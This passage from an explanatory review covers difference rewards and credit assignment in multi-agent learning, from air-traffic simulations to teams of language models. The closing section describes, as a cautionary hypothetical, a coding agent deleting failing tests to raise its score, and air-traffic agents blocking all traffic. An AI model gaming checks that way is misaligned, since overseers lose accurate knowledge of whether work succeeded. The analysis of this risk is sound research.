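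Curran, Agogino and Tumer (2013), in *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*, used a tougher baseline, a greedy scheduler that delays each flight on the ground, one minute at a time, until its route no longer takes any sector over its limit. This eliminates congestion, so G depends only on total delay. Each of 35,844 aircraft was an agent that chose a ground delay of up to ten minutes before the scheduler made its changes. Agents using difference rewards did up to 30% better than the scheduler alone. They started from the scheduler's solution, so the gain is an improvement on an existing plan, which is arguably what an airline or the FAA would care about.

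Computing the exact difference reward would have required the scheduler to redo the whole timetable for every aircraft. Curran and colleagues therefore grouped aircraft that flew through similar sectors and computed each aircraft's reward by rescheduling only its own group, which made learning up to 1,000 times faster. More groups saved more time but gave worse results. Because the groups overlapped, the reward left out some of an aircraft's effects on others, much as it does when a guessed effect set is too small.

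In *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow* (2008), Tumer and Agogino call their method "readily deployable" because it fits into existing procedures. However, their results come from FACET simulations, and no evidence of operational use has been found.

### Learning a model of G

Another way to avoid repeated simulations is to train a model that predicts G from the agents' actions. The program can then calculate both terms of the difference reward with the model.

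Proper and Tumer (2012), in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, used neural networks to estimate difference rewards. For each airport, one network predicted delay and another predicted congestion, based on the spacing set at the surrounding fixes. They trained the networks on 10,000 random examples from FEATS, a faster simulator they had built. To estimate an agent's difference reward, they took the model's prediction for the actual settings and subtracted its prediction with that agent's spacing set to zero.

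A model with small errors in G could still give a poor difference reward, because one agent's effect may be smaller than the errors. Splitting the model by airport helps because the predictions for airports an agent doesn't influence don't depend on its action, so they cancel exactly, along with their errors.

The estimated difference reward clearly beat the team reward, and by a wider margin in a simulation with 400 airports, 395 agents and 14,295 flights. Proper and Tumer also trained agents on the model's prediction of G itself. Those agents did about as well as agents trained on the real G, but slightly worse in the large simulation. So the gain came from the subtraction, not from using a model alone.

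Singh, Kumar and Lau (2021), in *Approximate Difference Rewards for Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, went further for systems with many similar agents. If aircraft are interchangeable, the reward depends only on how many are in each situation and what they do, and not on which aircraft they are. Singh and colleagues trained a model r to predict the system's reward from these numbers. Replacing one aircraft's situation s and action a with a default takes one aircraft out of one category and puts it into another. When there are M aircraft, this is a small change, and the slope of the model gives its approximate effect:

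D(s, a) ≈ (1/M) × [∂r/∂n(s, a) − ∂r/∂n(default)],

where n(s, a) is the share of aircraft in situation s that take action a. All the aircraft in a category have the same difference reward, so the program doesn't need a separate counterfactual for each one.

Singh and colleagues' agents controlled the speed of aircraft to avoid conflicts, in which two aircraft come too close together. In tests with up to 100 simulated aircraft, their method's advantage over other learning methods was greatest in heavy traffic. They also used 30 days of flight data from the airspace around London Heathrow, 20 for training and 10 for testing. In BlueSky, an open-source simulator, their method led to fewer conflicts than the other learning methods they plotted, and on most days all the learning methods did at least as well as a replay of the real flights.

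The approximation gets worse as the number of agents falls. In a separate navigation task with three agents, where changing one agent changes a third of the group, two established learning methods did better than Singh and colleagues' method. As they added agents, their method improved and the other two got worse.

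## Difference rewards in the training of today's AI agents

Deep reinforcement learning trains large neural networks to choose actions, often by policy gradient, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it and less likely when a low reward does. When many networks learn together from one team reward, they have the problem that Wolpert and Tumer described, and several later methods solve it with a subtraction like theirs.

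### COMA and Dr.Reinforce

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA for teams whose members each see only part of the situation. During training, an extra network called a critic sees everything. It estimates Q(a, r), the total reward the team can expect from now on if one agent does a and the rest do r. The agent then learns from

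A(a, r) = Q(a, r) − Σ π(a\*) Q(a\*, r),

where the sum runs over all the agent's possible actions a\* and π(a\*) is the probability that it currently gives to each.

Foerster and colleagues say that their work builds directly on Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards and that this formula has the same form as the aristocrat utility. Earlier methods needed a simulator or a learned model of G for the second term. The critic replaces these, and averaging removes the need to choose a default action.

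They also explain why earlier researchers mostly used fixed defaults. The weights in the average change as the agent learns, so an agent that tries to learn the value of each action is chasing a moving target. Policy gradient avoids this problem. If b is the subtracted term, which is the same whichever action the agent picks, its average effect on training is

Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) × b = b × ∇Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0,

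where ∇ stands for the change with respect to the network's settings. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the subtraction cancels out on average and only reduces noise. This is the learnability argument again. It also means that the subtraction gives agents no new direction to move in. They head where the team's expected reward would have sent them, but with fewer detours.

COMA was tested in small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. One comparison method used the same kind of critic but subtracted an estimate of the team's overall prospects, which isn't specific to any agent. Over 35 training runs, COMA won 87% of battles with three marines, while that method won 83%. The figures were 81% and 71% with five marines, 82% and 76% with five wraiths, and 47% and 39% with a mixed team.

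A critic has to predict everything that will happen after an action, which is hard. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, proposed using the reward itself. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, calculates

D(a, r) = R(a, r) − Σ π(a\*) R(a\*, r)

at each step, where R is the team's reward for that step, and adds up the results over the rest of the run. Castellini and colleagues take both the difference reward and the aristocrat utility from the Ames work, under those names. When R is unknown, a second version trains a network to predict it.

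Castellini and colleagues tested both versions on two grid-world tasks, in which agents had to spread out over landmarks or keep a moving prey in sight. The version with the true reward learned well at every team size. The version with a learned reward beat COMA throughout, but it did worse than the true-reward version on the landmark task as teams grew. The researchers had tuned the learning rates of all the methods on teams of three, which may have affected the results for larger teams.

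They also offer a proof that the subtraction doesn't change the average direction of training. The proof holds for the current step but has a gap when actions have later consequences. The subtracted terms for later steps use the situations the team actually reached, and those can depend on what the agent did earlier. This is the effect-set problem from the Ames theory. The later differences average out to zero whatever the agent did, so on average it learns only from the immediate effect of each action. That matters little when each step towards a landmark earns a reward at once, but an agent that had to fetch a key now to open a door later would get no credit for fetching the key. COMA's critic avoids this problem because Q includes later rewards.

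### Teams of language models

Companies now also run language models in teams. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, coordinates up to 300 sub-agents, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of a system trained to coordinate agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer parallel agents but, as of May 2026, had not disclosed whether they train these agents to work together.

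The training of AI agents often starts from a single score, such as whether the final answer is right, although the decisive mistake could be in any of dozens of messages. Few methods divide that score among agents. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 56 core credit-assignment methods for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026, and only four were for multiple agents.

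CCPO, from Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trains a Thinker that writes out some reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is

G(Thinker and Solver) − G(Solver alone).

G is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A Thinker gets 1 if the Solver is right only because of its help, 0 if the Solver would have been right anyway, and −1 if it leads the Solver to a wrong answer when the Solver would otherwise have been right. The team can't answer without the Solver, so the Solver's reward instead combines the team's score with the Solver's score when working alone.

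CCPO raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for four models compared with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45% on a set of competition problems. These were single runs, and CCPO used extra computation, so the small gains are weak evidence in its favor.

SHARP, described in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that assigns subtasks to workers, which can use tools such as web search. A worker's credit is the team's score minus the score with that worker's part masked out. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive credits. The planner and workers also receive the team reward and a reward for valid tool calls. SHARP averaged 32.56 across four sets of research questions, compared with 30.81 for the best method without individual credit. On one set,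 accuracy rose from 47.0% to 47.6% when only the planner received credit, to 48.0% when only the workers did, and to 50.8% when both did.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, a method that assigns credit to individual messages. C3 returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the job from each one. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives. This is close to the aristocrat utility, but it uses a few sampled messages instead of a full list of actions, because listing every possible message is impossible.

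Unlike the Ames method, CCPO and C3 re-run the rest of the conversation after changing an agent's message, so the designer doesn't need to list the agent's effect set. Later agents respond to the new message, and their responses reflect its effect. Resetting a conversation is easy, whereas re-running an air-traffic simulation for every agent took a lot of computation.

This method works only if the saved text contains everything that matters. If an agent has already changed a live website, restoring the conversation won't undo the change. Zhang's survey of credit methods includes a proof that, when something relevant is hidden, it may be impossible to tell from the text, actions and scores whether an action helped or harmed.

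The papers differ in how directly they draw on the Ames research. Chen and colleagues cite Wolpert and Tumer for difference rewards and describe their own baseline as related. Li and colleagues cite COMA but none of the Ames papers, and SHARP's stated starting point is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. CCPO and SHARP share the form of difference rewards, but their citations show no direct influence from Ames.

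### C3 against a shared score

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a team of two agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. A Reasoner wrote a plan, and an Actor read it and gave the final answer. The agents trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

For each problem, C3 sampled two plans and four answers to each plan. If three of the four answers to one plan are right and only one of the four answers to the other is right, the plans score 0.75 and 0.25, so their credits are +0.5 and −0.5. Among the answers to the better plan, each right answer gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1.

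The two comparison methods also had eight answers per problem, but from eight separate runs. MAGRPO gave both agents the same credit, based on how the run's score compared with the other runs. MAPPO used a critic to estimate how well the team was likely to do. Chen and colleagues trained each method five times and limited every message to 512 tokens, or roughly a page of text. These are the average percentages of right answers:

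| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

On MATH500, C3 scored 8.3 points higher than MAGRPO, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.5 to 9.1. The other differences between the two were not statistically significant. CMATH and GSM8K are easy enough that the model had little room to improve, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

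C3's lead on MATH500 nearly vanished when messages could be longer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 scored 89.5%, MAPPO 88.9% and the untrained model 88.5%. At that limit, even the untrained model did better than any of the trained teams with 512 tokens, so much of C3's advantage may have come from learning to fit solutions into 512 tokens. The MAPPO version also divided each message's credit by its length, while C3 did not, which could have affected how concise the agents became. But C3 needed 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, because it reused each plan for four answers.

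In a separate test, Chen and colleagues measured the credit directly. They ran each alternative message 16 more times and used the results as a reference ranking. C3's ranking, based on four runs per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. The correlation between two independent reference rankings was only 0.73, so C3 was close to the practical maximum.

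C3's credits for the team's opening message were less reliable in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split C3's runs into halves and compared the two resulting rankings of alternative opening messages. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents but 0.01 for ten. The first of the ten agents only restated the problem, and its wording made almost no difference to the final answer, so training on those credits would mostly mean training on noise.

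### Difference rewards and the Shapley value

SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, but the credit SHARP calculates is a difference reward. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. Its difference reward is the amount it adds when it joins last.

Suppose two workers search for a fact and either can find it alone, so G = 1 if at least one of them takes part. Removing one leaves G at 1, so both difference rewards are 0. Whoever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each worker's Shapley value, the average over both joining orders, is ½. If the task instead needs both workers, removing either one reduces G to 0, so both difference rewards are 1. The Shapley values are still ½ each, because whoever joins second adds 1.

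Shapley values always add up to what the team achieved, so they are attractive for dividing a fixed sum. Difference rewards here add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, but they show what would happen if one agent left. Zero credit doesn't show that an agent is useless, since the agent may only be redundant. In SHARP's results, only about 13% of sub-agents had positive credit even after training, and about 4% had negative credit. Some of the rest may have done good work that another agent duplicated.

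Shapley values are not always factored. Suppose two rovers can each visit a point worth 10 or a point worth 4, and only one visit to each point counts. If both go to the first point, the Shapley value gives them 5 each. A rover that moved to the other point would raise G from 10 to 14, but its Shapley value would drop from 5 to 4. The same move would raise its difference reward from 0 to 4.

Shapley values also take more computation. For ten agents, they require scoring 1,024 possible groups, while difference rewards require 11 scores. Li and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out one agent is not a full Shapley estimate and can mislead when agents interact in complicated ways.

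### Settling for a poor equilibrium

Agents with factored rewards can still get stuck. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. G is 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Once both choose B, an agent that switches alone lowers G by 6 and its own difference reward by the same amount. Neither will switch, although both would gain by switching together. They would still be stuck if G were only 0.01 when both choose B, so in general there is no limit to how bad an equilibrium can be.

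The proofs for COMA and Dr.Reinforce likewise guarantee only a local optimum, where small changes don't improve performance. Castellini and colleagues suspected that some of their teams, and some trained with COMA, had settled on poor solutions before the learned estimates became accurate enough to guide them.

Every equilibrium under the difference reward reaches at least half the best possible G if an extra agent never lowers G and adds no more to a large team than to a small one. Rovers meet both conditions when only the best observation of each point counts. Adrian Vetta proved a general version of this guarantee in 2002, and Jason Marden and Adam Wierman later studied its implications for designing agents' rewards.

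The argument starts with a team at an equilibrium of value E and adds a second team that behaves as in the best arrangement, whose value is B. The two teams together score at least B. Each member of the second team adds no more than the difference reward its counterpart in the first team could get by switching to the same behaviour. At equilibrium, that is no more than the difference reward the counterpart already gets. The first team's difference rewards add up to at most E, so the second team adds at most E, and B can't be more than 2E.

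Other rewards can do better than the difference reward on some tasks. The table compares three ways to reward two rovers that visit the same point. Each rover gets nothing (the difference reward), half the point's value (the Shapley value), or a fifth of the point's value. A rover alone at a point gets the full value. The last three columns give G at the worst equilibrium.

| Points within reach | Best G | Nothing | Half each | A fifth each |
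|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rover: 10 or 9. The other: the same 10, or 1 | 19 | 11 | 19 | 19 |
| Both rovers: 10 or 4 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Both rovers: 10 or 1 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, the difference reward can leave one rover at the point worth 10 and the other at the point worth 1. The second rover would get no reward for joining the first, so it never gives the first a reason to move to the point worth 9. Even a small reward for sharing a point makes them leave these positions.

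Martin Gairing showed in 2009 that, for covering tasks like this one, a carefully chosen sharing rule raises the guarantee from 50% of the best G to about 63%. Dario Paccagnan, Rahul Chandan and Marden later showed how to calculate the rule with the best guarantee for a wider class of tasks. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the best arrangement may no longer be an equilibrium. With the difference reward it always is, because no agent can improve on it alone. But when rovers sharing a point each get a fifth of its value, the rover at the point worth 1 can earn 2 by moving to share the point worth 10, so the team abandons the best arrangement.

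None of these sharing rules helps the two agents choosing between A and B. The agents need a way to change their choices together, or enough random exploration to find the better choice.

### When G is wrong

All these methods take G as given. Chen and colleagues describe C3's credit as exact "for the terminal reward it is given". Their reward depends only on the final answer, so a plan that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning earns as much credit as a sound one.

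Better credit assignment can make a badly chosen G more harmful. Suppose a team of coding agents is scored by the share of tests that pass, and 30 of 100 tests fail. If one agent deletes the failing tests, G rises from 0.7 to 1, and that agent's difference reward rises by 0.3. The difference reward makes deleting tests easy to learn, whereas with a team reward, noise from the other agents' work might have hidden the benefit.

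Something similar happened in the air-traffic tests, where agents blocked all the traffic when G did not penalize delay. Blocking traffic scored well under G, so dividing the credit among the agents differently would not have let the aircraft through.
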